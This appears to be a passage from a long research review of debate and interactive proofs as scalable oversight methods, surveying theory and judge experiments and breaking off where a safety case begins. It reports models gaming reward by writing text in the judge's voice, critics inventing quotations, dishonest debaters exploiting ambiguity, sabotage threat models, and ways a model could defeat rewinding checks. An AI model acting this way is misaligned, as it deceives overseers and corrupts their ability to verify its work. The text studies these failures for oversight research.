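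Hu and colleagues compared voting with a two-agent discussion that ends in a moderator's verdict. Each method could generate up to 960 tokens per question. On questions that require combining several facts, Llama 3.1 8B scored 43.7% with discussion and 40.3% with voting, while Ministral 3 8B scored 47.0% with discussion and 49.0% with voting. On school mathematics, discussion scored 23 points lower than voting for Llama and about five points higher for Ministral, whose voting results suffered from the sampling problem described earlier.

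Llama's small gain on the multi-fact questions is the net result of many changes in both directions. Discussion corrected 47 of voting's wrong answers and made 37 of its right answers wrong. In 17 of the 47 corrections, all three votes had agreed on the wrong answer, so a consistency check would have given no warning. But the votes had also been unanimous in 18 of the 37 cases where discussion replaced a right answer. Both methods had a limit of 960 tokens, but discussion used more of it. On these questions, a typical discussion used 422–518 tokens, depending on the model, and a typical vote used 26–117.

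*Think More or Read More?* (2026) matched token budgets more closely, at six levels from 6,000 to 32,000. Discussion and voting both scored about 94%, and neither ever led by more than 0.7 points. A group of copies beat one agent that reasoned at greater length, but voting gave the same benefit without the copies exchanging messages.

Using different models does not reliably improve discussion. In *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), most mixed teams scored between the best and worst single-model teams. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) found that copies with the same evidence added little new in a second round and mainly adjusted their existing judgments.

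### Why these comparisons do not settle the case of judged debate

The discussion experiments measure whether a team of models answers more accurately. An overseer using judged debate wants to know whether a weaker judge can tell that an answer is wrong. These results can differ because, when a solver and its critic can both detect that an answer is wrong, discussion gives neither of them new information, but the critic can still help the judge recognize the error.

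The incentives differ too, since no agent in these discussions was rewarded for exposing an error. Choi and colleagues' update rule makes every agent move towards what the others have said. Most of the experiments also used models with seven or eight billion parameters, which are far weaker than current frontier models, and did not train them to argue.

Voting also can't always replace debate. It requires the overseer to count matching answers, which is hard when each answer is a safety report or a long computer program. And if a model has learned to give a misleading answer because its judge rewards that answer, a vote among copies will probably return the same one.

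Some of the evidence from discussions nevertheless suggests a risk for judged debate. The agents often rejected correct arguments or accepted wrong ones. A judge of similar ability could make the same mistakes, even with an honest and well-informed critic.

A direct test would keep the judge and the proposed answers fixed and change only the critic, which would be either a copy of the proposer or an equally capable model trained on different data. The experimenters would compare how often the judge caught wrong answers with each critic, separating errors the proposer could recognise from those it could not. Copies should do well on the first group if incentives are enough, and the other model should do better on the second if Young's argument is right.

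## Can questioning one model replace a debate between two?

A critic that is a copy of the model it criticises has no information the model lacks, so an overseer might drop the critic and question the model directly. Complexity theorists have studied this kind of questioning since the 1980s through interactive proofs, in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weak verifier that a claim is true. The verifier may choose questions at random. An honest prover must be able to convince the verifier of a true claim, and no prover may have more than a small chance of convincing it of a false one.

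### How random questions expose a lie

The formula "*x* or *y*" is true in three of the four possible cases. Suppose a dishonest prover claims it is true in all four. The verifier first turns the formula into arithmetic. With 1 for true and 0 for false, *x* + *y* − *xy* has the same value as "*x* or *y*", so the number of true cases is the sum of this expression over the four cases. Both sides calculate modulo 101, which means the numbers start again from 0 after 100.

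1. The prover adds up the cases *y* = 0 and *y* = 1 and states the result as a function of *x*. The correct function is *x* + 1.
2. The verifier adds the function's values at *x* = 0 and *x* = 1, which must give the claimed total. The correct function gives 1 + 2 = 3. To support a total of 4, the prover has to send a different function, such as the constant 2.
3. The verifier picks a random *x* from 0 to 100, say 17, and asks the prover to justify the function's value there. The prover has said 2, but the correct value is 18.
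4. The prover states a function of *y* whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 2, such as the constant 1. The correct function for *x* = 17 is 17 − 16*y*.
5. The verifier picks a random *y*, works out 17 − 16*y*, and rejects the claim if the prover's function gives a different value.

The prover may send only straight lines, and two different lines share at most one point. Each random choice therefore gives the prover at most a 1 in 101 chance of escaping detection, or about 2% in total. The verifier could have checked the four cases here directly, but a formula with 100 variables has 2¹⁰⁰ cases, and the protocol needs only about 100 rounds to check it.

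Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that an unlimited prover can use such methods to convince a verifier of the answer to any problem in PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve using memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the problem, even if the solution takes exponentially long. A typical example is whether the first player in a long game has a winning strategy. Two debaters can settle that by playing the game. Irving and colleagues proved that debate between unlimited debaters can settle exactly the same class of problems, so adding a second unlimited model does not widen the range of problems that can be settled.

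This questioning is much more demanding than a check for contradictions in what a model volunteers. In the earlier test with ten questions and their negations, a model could pass in 1,024 ways, only one of them entirely correct. Here the verifier chooses each question after the prover has committed to an answer, so the prover cannot prepare for it. But checking consistency alone would still not expose the lie. The dishonest prover's answers are consistent with each other, since 2 + 2 = 4 and 1 + 1 = 2. The verifier catches the lie only because it can calculate 17 − 16*y* independently.

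### Computations that consult a person

The verifier's last calculation sets *x* to 17, although only 0 (false) and 1 (true) have a meaning. A formula can still be calculated at 17, but many tasks depend on human judgment, such as whether a person finds a contract clause clear. A person can judge an actual clause, but 17 doesn't correspond to any clause they could read.

Theorists represent the person as a human-judgment oracle, a black box that answers questions but cannot be rewritten as arithmetic. A result relativises if it still holds when all parties can consult the same oracle, whatever that oracle is. Shamir's theorem does not relativise, but the theorem about debate does, because the debaters make only real moves and the final position is an ordinary question for the oracle. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, quote the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team's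 view that interactive proofs must relativise to be relevant to AI safety.

A cleverer proof system could not remove the obstacle in general. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2025) prove in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist* that when computations query a random oracle, no verifier can reliably check all of them with far less work than running them, even if the verifier may ask questions and the prover has limited computing power.

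Chen and colleagues explain the difficulty intuitively. If the result depends on all of the oracle's answers being right, the verifier has to check every one. As in the search for leaked test questions among 1,000 batches of training data, a few random checks will probably miss a single wrong answer. An opponent who knows where the wrong answer is can point to it.

### Doubly-efficient debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* turns this advantage into a theorem. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives a plain version of the protocol:

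1. The first debater carries out the task and writes down every step, including a prediction of each human judgment the task requires.
2. The second debater points to one step that it considers wrong.
3. The verifier checks only that step, which takes at most one question to a person. The first debater wins if the step is correct.

A contract with ten thousand passages therefore requires the same amount of human judgment as one with ten. The honest debater also needs only slightly more computing time than the task takes, even against an opponent with unlimited time. In the 2018 theorem, it might have needed exponential time.

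People disagree, so a second version of the protocol uses probabilities. Suppose the task is to review studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, leaving out any study with a clear methodological flaw. The first debater excludes a study and predicts that three quarters of raters would find such a flaw in it. If the second debater disputes this prediction, the verifier asks raters. The first debater wins if the share who find a flaw is close enough to three quarters.

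Small errors in many predictions could add up, so this version limits their effect on the result. If changing the oracle shifts every probability by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final answer must shift by less than *K* points. The number of human judgments then grows with *K*² but not with the length of the task. It can still be large, since for *K* = 1 the numbers in the published protocol imply about 20 million ratings of the disputed step. A tighter analysis could lower that, but the verifier would still have to measure the raters' opinions to within a fraction of a percentage point.

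The theorems also assume that the debaters can predict human judgments accurately, and that a person with enough time could have checked the whole written record. Human judgments are used only in training. Afterwards, the overseer trusts the first debater's output unless the second objects, so the overseer relies heavily on the second debater having learned to object when it should.

A capable model may also take shortcuts that no person can judge. If a solution has 1,000 of these shortcuts and each expands into 1,000 steps that a person could check, the full record has a million steps. The debaters could expand only the disputed shortcut, for a total of 2,000 steps. But the second debater then has to know which shortcut gave a wrong result, and obfuscated arguments become possible again.

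### When one prover is enough

Chen and colleagues object that debate needs two models with equal abilities and the right incentives, at least one of which tells the truth. They construct proofs with a single prover for two situations where the impossibility result does not apply.

In the first situation, the computation is ε-robust, meaning that its result stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. Suppose the question is whether a majority of 1,000 people would say a policy is clear, and 700 would. Changing up to 199 answers still leaves a majority, so this computation is 0.199-robust.

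The verifier can check the prover's claim about the majority as follows:

1. The prover commits to a list of all 1,000 answers by sending a short cryptographic fingerprint of it. Changing an answer later would change the fingerprint.
2. The prover shows that the listed answers lead to the claimed result. This no longer involves the oracle, so the usual proof methods work.
3. The verifier picks some people at random, has the prover reveal their listed answers, and asks those people directly.

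If the prover falsely claims that there is no majority, at least 200 of the listed answers must be wrong. Each random check then has at least a 20% chance of finding a wrong one, and 20 checks have about a 99% chance. Twenty checks would still be enough with a million people and the same proportions, because the number of questions to the oracle depends on 1/ε, not on the size of the computation. Robustness is a special case of the low-sensitivity condition in Li and colleagues' debate protocol.

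The fingerprint protects only against provers with limited computing power. Chen and colleagues also give a version that needs no cryptography, but it requires more rounds and more work from the verifier.

In the second situation, the oracle's answers follow a polynomial of low degree. For example, a database might have 101 entries that are known to follow a straight line modulo 101, and a computation might read only the first entry. A prover who lies about that entry must commit to a different line, which can agree with the true one in at most one place. A verifier who looks up one random entry therefore has at least a 100 in 101 chance of exposing the lie. The computation does not have to be robust here, because lying about one entry forces the prover to give false values for nearly all of them.

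Any database of zeros and ones can be extended to a low-degree polynomial in several variables. The verifier then needs a trustworthy source for the polynomial's values between the original entries. Somebody could compute these for a fixed copy of the web, but human judgment has no such values, so an overseer would have to rely on robustness there.

Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is natural in this case. People make mistakes, so a result that changes with one person's answer isn't worth much, and an overseer can add redundancy by rephrasing a question or asking several people. This is persuasive for a majority opinion, but less so for their opening example, a legal contract in which every passage must be correct. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* uses the same example and mentions misplaced commas that cost companies and governments millions of dollars.

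Having several people judge each passage does not make such a contract easy to check. Suppose it has 1,000 passages, and eleven people judge each one, with the majority deciding. If all eleven would reject one bad passage, a dishonest prover has to misreport only six of the 11,000 judgments to hide it. Checking one judgment at random finds a false answer with probability 6/11,000, which is lower than the 1/1,000 chance with one judge per passage. Asking more people protects against careless judges, but it doesn't make a single bad passage easier to find. In such cases an opponent who can find the passage can point the overseer directly to it, which random questions to a single prover can't do.

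### Cross-examination

A debater can also use consistency against an opponent. In *Writeup*, a 2020 account of experiments at OpenAI, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues found that dishonest debaters often escaped refutation by being ambiguous. In one physics debate, "the iceberg's displacement" could refer to the ice alone or to the ice and the air bubble inside it. The dishonest debater used whichever meaning suited each objection, and explaining the trick to the judge took more text than the rules allowed.

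A simpler example of theirs concerns prime numbers. There are four primes up to 10 (2, 3, 5 and 7). A dishonest debater says there are five, because there are three up to 5 and two between 5 and 10. If "between" includes 5, both counts are right, but adding them counts 5 twice. If it excludes 5, the second count is wrong, because only 7 lies between 5 and 10. A debater who can wait to choose what "between" means can use the first meaning to defend the counts and the second to defend adding them.

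Barnes and colleagues therefore let a debater question a copy of the opponent, restored to the moment when it made the claim. The copy has to say whether "between" includes 5 without knowing which part of the argument will be challenged. If copies always give the same answer, the honest debater knows where the mistake is, and if their answers vary, it can show the judge the contradiction. The rules allow about ten attempts at a question, so a copy that answered yes or no at random would have a 99.8% chance of contradicting itself.

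An overseer can easily restore an earlier copy of a language model by removing the later messages from its context. Human debaters cannot forget what they have heard, so Barnes and colleagues had to approximate the rule, for example by replaying the debate from the earlier round.

The same rule can hurt an honest debater. If the debater misunderstands a question one time in ten, ten attempts will produce at least one wrong answer 65% of the time, and a dishonest opponent may show the judge that one. Barnes and colleagues also worry about evasive answers and unstable training. A debater has to be predictable to its own copies but unpredictable to its opponent, and when the opponent is the same model, there may be no stable strategy.

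Cross-examination forces a debater to commit to an argument, but someone still has to find its flaws. In the same project, some arguments were too large for either debater to understand, a problem that the 2020 work on obfuscated arguments later examined.

### Isolated provers and rewinding

Questioning separate copies of a model is like questioning two suspects in separate rooms. They may have agreed on a story, but neither hears the questions put to the other. In complexity theory, a verifier who questions two isolated provers can check answers to problems in a class called NEXP, whose solutions may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check directly. NEXP is believed to be much larger than PSPACE. Adding cross-examination to debate also extends it from PSPACE to NEXP. Like Shamir's theorem, the theorem about isolated provers fails when the computation consults an oracle.

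In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) get a similar effect from one model. The verifier saves the model's state once the model has settled on its answers, asks for one of them, restores the saved state, and asks for another. No answer can depend on the verifier's other questions, so the answers are equivalent to a list the model wrote in advance. Rewinding replaces the cryptographic fingerprint in Chen and colleagues' protocol, and the guarantee holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power. The method still requires a robust computation.

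Such a list is useful even though every answer comes from the same model. When an overseer takes a majority vote among repeated answers, a shared misconception counts as agreement. In the rewinding protocol, agreement between the restored copies only gives the verifier something fixed to compare with the oracle, and is not treated as evidence that the copies are right.

Guan and colleagues tested how many queries the verifier needs, using images of handwritten digits. Their oracle was a classifier that guesses a digit from six visible pixels. The computation ran the classifier on up to 67 million random selections of six pixels from one image and took a majority vote. In a typical case, about 31% of the classifier's answers would have had to change to reverse the result. The verifier needed only about 76 queries, because if 31% of the answers were false, the chance that 76 random checks would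 all miss them is less than one in a trillion.

In the largest test, the verifier took about an eighth as long as running the computation directly, while the prover took about 59 times as long. The oracle's answers came from a precomputed table, so the verifier would save more time if each query were a slow human judgment. Guan and colleagues chose images for which the classifier's majority was correct and fairly robust. They report runs with honest provers, and the protection against dishonest ones comes from the proof.

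That proof fails if the model can store information somewhere the verifier doesn't reset. An agent that can write to a file or message other agents could record which questions it has already answered. So an overseer would have to isolate the model completely during questioning, which is easier in a dedicated test than while the agent is working.

### When the person checking makes mistakes

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* gives a protocol for a person who may get some checks wrong. The person questions one model about a fixed claim, and each check the claim passes adds evidence. The person accepts the claim once the evidence reaches a threshold, and rejects it if a check fails or the allotted rounds run out.

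In one of its examples, the model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts, and the organiser checks randomly chosen requirements against fixed records. Suppose there are 20 requirements, the organiser makes a mistake in 1% of checks, and wants to accept a faulty schedule at most 5% of the time. If a faulty schedule breaks only one requirement, it passes each check with a probability of at most 0.95 + 0.01 = 0.96, so the organiser needs 74 checks. A sound schedule passes all 74 only if the organiser makes no mistakes, which has a probability of 0.99⁷⁴, or about 48%.

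| Requirements a faulty schedule breaks | Random checks needed | Sound schedules accepted |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 20 | 74 | 48% |
| At least 5 of 20 | 11 | 90% |
| At least 10 of 20 | 5 | 95% |

In the first row, the organiser would do better to check all 20 requirements once, accepting about 82% of sound schedules and at most 1% of faulty ones. Random checks save effort only if a false claim has to be wrong in many places, the same condition that Chen and colleagues needed.

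Some claims have this property once the verifier asks the right question. If a model says that the product of two large tables of numbers *A* and *B* is *C*, the verifier can pick a random column *r* of zeros and ones and compare *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*. This takes much less arithmetic than multiplying *A* by *B*, and a wrong product passes at most half the time, even if only one entry is wrong. If the verifier makes no arithmetic mistakes, five tests with independently chosen columns let through at most 1 in 32 wrong products. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* gives conditions under which several small checks are more reliable than one large one for a person with limited attention, though its example assumes how much mental effort the checks take.

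Its experiments used a second language model in place of the person, on difficult science and general-knowledge questions. For some pairs of models, but not others, the answers that the verifier accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest. When the experimenters told the prover to defend a wrong answer, the verifier rejected most of the defences. Unlike the random checks on a schedule, questions in ordinary language have no known probability of exposing an error, so the theorems can't be used to calculate how often such a verifier will be fooled.

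## Do judges decide better after a debate?

Only experiments can show how often a judge falls for a bad argument made in ordinary language, and their findings depend on what they compare debate with. Researchers can have judges answer alone to measure how much they already know, hear a consultant to measure what one-sided advocacy adds, or read a single critique to test whether a debate needs to go beyond the first objection. Few experiments make all three comparisons, which is one reason their results seem to conflict.

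### Debates about a hidden text

Many of the early experiments used QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long texts. The debaters could read the text, but the judge saw only the quotations they chose. Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that one or two turns of debate did not make human judges significantly more accurate. Julian Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that debates between skilled people helped judges more than a consultant did, but debates between copies of GPT-4 did not. Akbir Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that weaker judges became more accurate when the debaters were stronger or more persuasive models. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that judges became more accurate when the debaters were trained against themselves.

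When the judge can't read the source text, debate has an advantage that has little to do with reasoning. A consultant defending a false answer can leave out the sentence that refutes it, but in a debate the opponent can quote that sentence and give the judge a new fact. Elasky and colleagues note that debate's lead over consultancy shrinks when judges can read the passage.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to mathematics, coding, logic and images, where the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Debate's lead over consultancy was smaller on these tasks, and judges did not consistently do better with a debate than when they answered alone.

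### One critique of a visible answer

In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues published a study in which the judge could also see everything. The critic was a copy of the proposer, and the judge was a weaker model from the same family. The tasks were 976 competition coding problems and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver has to infer a rule from example grids.

The study scores judges by macro-F1, which weights performance on correct and incorrect solutions equally. A judge who approved all of Claude Opus 4.6's puzzle solutions would be right about 61% of the time but score only 38 out of 100.

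Debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points in three of the five model pairings and made no significant difference in the other two. One of the three gains fell to seven points when the judge had a simpler prompt. The judges improved mainly by approving fewer wrong solutions, and they rejected correct ones about as often.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, added three pairings on mathematics in June. The scores for all eight were:

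| Task | Proposer and critic / judge | Solution only | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |
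| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |

Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped in five of eight pairings when compared with consultancy. Compared with showing the judge only the solution, debate gave a clear improvement in four. In the gpt-oss pairing on mathematics, the judge scored six points higher with debate than with consultancy, but no higher than with the solution alone. Debate came out ahead of consultancy there because the consultant had persuaded the judge to approve wrong solutions.

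Continuing the debate past the first critique made little difference. Judging after one critique scored within two points of judging after a full debate in seven pairings, and five points higher in the eighth. An overseer who only needs a verdict could therefore stop the debate after the critic's first statement.

In the original five pairings, the critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. When the gpt-oss judge reached a correct verdict on code, it had checked the solution itself 67–82% of the time with only a proposer, but 16–31% of the time with a critic as well. With only five pairings, it is hard to separate the effects of the critic's advantage and the judge's checking from that of general ability.

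### Objection or second opinion?

The critic in these experiments could agree with the proposer and had no incentive to attack a solution it believed was correct. In a comment on the June post, Julian Michael wrote that this sounded less like adversarial debate than "a scaffolded grader". He also suspected that macro-F1 favoured debate, because it gives higher scores to judges whose verdicts are evenly split. Elasky and colleagues replied with figures for ordinary accuracy, which was 2.5 to 10.9 points higher with debate than with consultancy in the five successful pairings. The gains are therefore real, but they may come from the judge hearing a better-informed second opinion.

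Some of the evidence supports that explanation. In the three successful pairings of the May study, the judge's score was within three points of the critic's. The judge Qwen3.5-35B had a recall (the share of cases in a class that a judge identifies correctly) of 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong. Questions that mislead the critic are probably harder for the judge too, so this drop overstates the critic's influence. Still, Elasky and colleagues think the judge often accepted the critic's view without scrutiny. A judge that does this would do as well if the critic only said "correct" or "incorrect" and gave no reasons.

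Extra computation is easier to rule out as the cause of the gap between consultancy and debate. On the coding tasks, Elasky and colleagues replaced the critic with a second, independent consultant, so that the judge had a similar amount of extra material to read. This did not close the gap. They have not run this control on the logic puzzles.

The research group Arcadia Alignment tried another control in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026). Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote many solutions to each question, and the researchers kept the one that a weaker judge rated highest. This imitates training, which also pushes a model towards whatever the judge rates highly. For coding questions, choosing from more solutions without a critic raised the judge's ratings but made the chosen solutions correct less often, whereas adding a critic made them correct more often as the number of solutions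 grew.

A control experiment then removed the critic and let the proposer think for as many tokens as the longest debate had used. Debate still did better on coding and on puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, an earlier version of ARC-AGI-2, but longer thinking helped more on formal mathematical proofs. The main experiments used only 28 questions, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain. Although the control matches the debate's computation, it gives the judge different material to read, since the judge sees the critique but not the proposer's extra thinking.

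### When exactly one side is right

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, the judge was right 62.1% of the time after disagreement resolution, in which the two models may change their answers, and 49.2% after debate. The test used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which the two models had disagreed and exactly one of them was right. The averages, including the comparison conditions, were:

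| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge answers alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two consultants who do not see each other's arguments | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Always follow the more accurate of the two models | 64.6% |

On average, the debaters' arguments did not help the judge choose between their two answers. Debate raised the judge's accuracy by 30 points, but only to 50%. A judge who knows that one of the two answers is right can reach that by tossing a coin. The judge did better after hearing two separate consultants than after hearing the same models argue with each other.

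Disagreement resolution did better mainly because the two models agreed on an answer before the judge decided. They reached a consensus at least 96% of the time, and the judge accepted it in all but two of 607 cases. The 62.1% therefore mostly measures how often the models persuaded each other of the right answer. An overseer who knew which model was usually better would have scored slightly higher by ignoring the discussion. The procedure also relies on both models trying to find the truth, but an overseer needs debate most when one of them might not be.

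These averages combine very different results across tasks. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o-mini judged 64% of debates correctly with one pair of models and 69% with the other. On questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test, it judged only 35% and 33% correctly, respectively, which is worse than choosing between the two answers at random. A judge may be able to check short scientific reasoning but find the wrong side more persuasive when it can't follow either argument.

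### People and models as judges

The October 2026 paper *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* compares human judges with weaker AI judges. Its debates were about obscure scientific and technical developments. One was about whether US policy in the 1970s limited an existing market for supersonic aircraft or focused on exploratory research. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each made three statements of up to 100 words, and the judge chose an answer before and after reading them.

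People were right 41.3% of the time before a debate and 57.6% afterwards. With a consultant, their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group's improvement is statistically significant, but the group happened to start below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of the increase may be a return towards that level. A second group, whose members later discussed the case with each other, went from 52.0% to 63.0% after reading the debate. That increase was not significant after correction for multiple tests, but it makes it less likely that a return towards 50% explains all of the first group's improvement. The final nine-point gap between debate and consultancy could also be due to chance, because each group had fewer than 100 people.

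Combining several people's verdicts gave the best results. With each vote weighted by the judge's confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people talk to each other after the debate did not improve the results further.

The language models gave mixed results:

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
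| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma are statistically significant. Most of these models probably knew the facts from their training data, so they had little to learn from a debate. Khan's judges, by contrast, could not have known what was in a hidden story. The paper suggests that debate is better at supplying missing information than at correcting a belief the judge already holds.

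The researchers also instructed some model judges to hold a false belief about the general topic. Under that instruction, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13% to 8% after debate, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 4% to 20%. A model that keeps its false belief may be obeying the instruction to play a role, so these results are weak evidence of how models revise their own beliefs.

The contrast between people and models in the title may not hold elsewhere. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate on claims about COVID-19 and climate change, and its model judges with assigned personas were more accurate than its human judges.

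The gap in ability between judge and debaters may explain some of the differences. Kenton and colleagues' 2024 study found that debate could lower accuracy if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. That fits Gemma's collapse, the failures of the weakest Qwen pairing, and the earlier finding that debate overtakes disagreement resolution as the judge gets stronger. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) also found that skill at judging debates improves with general ability. The people in the October study don't fit this pattern neatly. They presumably knew far less about the topics than Opus 4.5 but still benefited, perhaps because people can be good at weighing two short arguments about a fact they don't know.

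### Persuasive style

All these experiments used free-form debate, in which the debaters write ordinary prose and the judge has to work out which points matter. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) examine this format in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*. One possible weakness is that judges respond to how an argument sounds.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested this with 369 people and four detective stories. Each person read a six-turn debate in which one side accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments in one of four ways:

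- making an early claim that might anchor the reader's judgment;
- adding length;
- including logical fallacies;
- using technical-sounding jargon.

These changes moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 14.2. Estimates for the four individual techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant. The researchers kept only debates in which the rewriting swayed at least one of six language models, so such rewriting may have a smaller effect on average.

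Only 30% of participants correctly identified which side used the manipulative style. Those who did chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Warning judges about such techniques might help, although people who notice them may also be better at judging arguments in general. Among participants who explained their verdict, those who cited physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest.

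Liu and colleagues also found that people were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The order was fixed for each story, so these figures compare two stories with two others, and some of the difference may be due to the stories. The study shows that style can distort a verdict. It had no group that judged the cases without a debate, so it can't show whether the distortion outweighs what people learn from the exchange.

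### What changes during training

Reward hacking is mainly a danger in training, and most of these experiments did not train their debaters. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports that language models that judge mathematics without being trained to do so are easy to exploit in this way.

Kenton and colleagues' August 2026 study compared RLAIF with debate over a long training run. The solver was a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Under RLAIF, the solver's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while its reward kept rising. Under debate, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. A solver trained on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that and RLAIF's peak. Avoiding the later fall is more useful than the higher peak, because an overseer without correct answers can't tell when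 to stop training.

The RLAIF solver had learned to write comments in the judge's voice. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments, and the judge's evaluations later shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. The solver did not learn to do this when the game included a critic.

Some of the delay in reward hacking may be due to slower learning. The researchers used a learning rate four times lower for debate to keep training stable, and only half of each batch trained the solver. Slower learning would delay reward hacking as well as real improvement, but it less obviously explains the higher peak.

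A second experiment compared different lengths of debate, using a judge weakened by removing its hidden reasoning and limiting its visible response to 50 words. This judge stayed accurate longest when the solver could reply to the critic, for less time with only a critic, and for the least time with no critic. Elasky and colleagues, by contrast, found that replies add nothing, but their debaters had not learned to exploit the judge, so there was less for a reply to correct. With the stronger judge, Kenton and colleagues also saw no benefit from the solver's reply.

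In early debate training runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won almost every debate, whether or not the solution was correct. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. With the weakened judge, the critic learned to invent quotations and to falsely accuse the solver of misreading the problem. The solver's answers still improved, so debate can be useful for training even if many of the arguments are dishonest.

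The judge was probably the main obstacle to better critics. The critic learned to classify solutions correctly when the researchers rewarded it for that, but it made slow progress when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. A critic can thus correctly classify a solution as wrong without being able to convince this judge that it is.

The evidence is less clear on whether the critic needs to learn. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, training with a fixed critic did not improve on RLAIF. Arcadia Alignment found that a fixed critic provided nearly all the benefit, and that selecting its most damaging objections added little. The results may differ because of how much the solver could adapt. Choosing the best of 20 solutions gives the solver fewer chances to exploit a fixed critic than a long training run does.

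### The missing comparison with a consistency check

None of these experiments compares debate with a consistency check that uses the same resources. A judge who does better after a debate may have learned only that the model's statements conflict, which the overseer could have found by asking the model more questions. Hu and colleagues compared discussion with voting, but their moderator was not a weaker judge overseeing a stronger model.

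A direct comparison, with the same judge throughout, could run as follows:

1. The experimenters collect answers from a strong model to questions with known solutions, including many that the model gets wrong.
2. For each answer, they spend a fixed number of tokens on a consistency check. The same model answers the question again, answers related questions, and reports any conflicts.
3. They spend the same number of tokens on a critique by a copy of the model that earns a reward if the judge rejects the answer.
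4. In a third condition, a copy that earns a reward for being right says only whether it agrees with the answer, after using the same number of tokens to think.
5. The judge sees the answer with one of these three additions and decides whether it is correct. The experimenters limit the first two additions to the same length.

The third condition would show how much the judge gains from a second opinion without reasons. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) comes with SOlib, a software package for testing oversight methods. SOlib might be a starting point.

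The experimenters should then separate the wrong answers that the consistency check flagged from those it missed. The second group matters more because it contains errors that the model repeats without contradicting itself. If the critique helps the judge reject more of these errors without also rejecting more correct answers, the judge has learned something from it that the consistency check could not provide. If critiques led the judge to reject 30% of the consistent wrong answers and 30% of the consistent right ones, the judge would have become more suspicious but no better at telling the two apart.

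The test would have to be large. Detecting an increase from 50% to 55% in the share of errors caught would take about 1,600 wrong answers in each condition, if each condition used different questions. Using the same questions in every condition would usually reduce that number.

A training version would need a separate run for each method, because each rewards different behaviour. A solver trained against a consistency check can get a high reward by giving the same wrong answer every time. Training with a critic should reduce that reward if the critic can expose the error.

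## What can a safety argument take from a debate result?

Even if debate makes judges more accurate on average, a developer still has to explain what that implies about a particular system. A safety case is a developer's step-by-step argument, supported by evidence, that a particular use of a system is safe. Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute sketched one for a system trained by debate, partly to identify what evidence is missing. They concluded that the argument is not strong with current techniques.

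The system in the sketch is an agent that does AI research for the company that built it. It works in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the datacentre. The sketch focuses on sabotage because a misaligned agent might fake data or hide a false claim in the paper.

### From debate training to safe use

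The case has four main claims:

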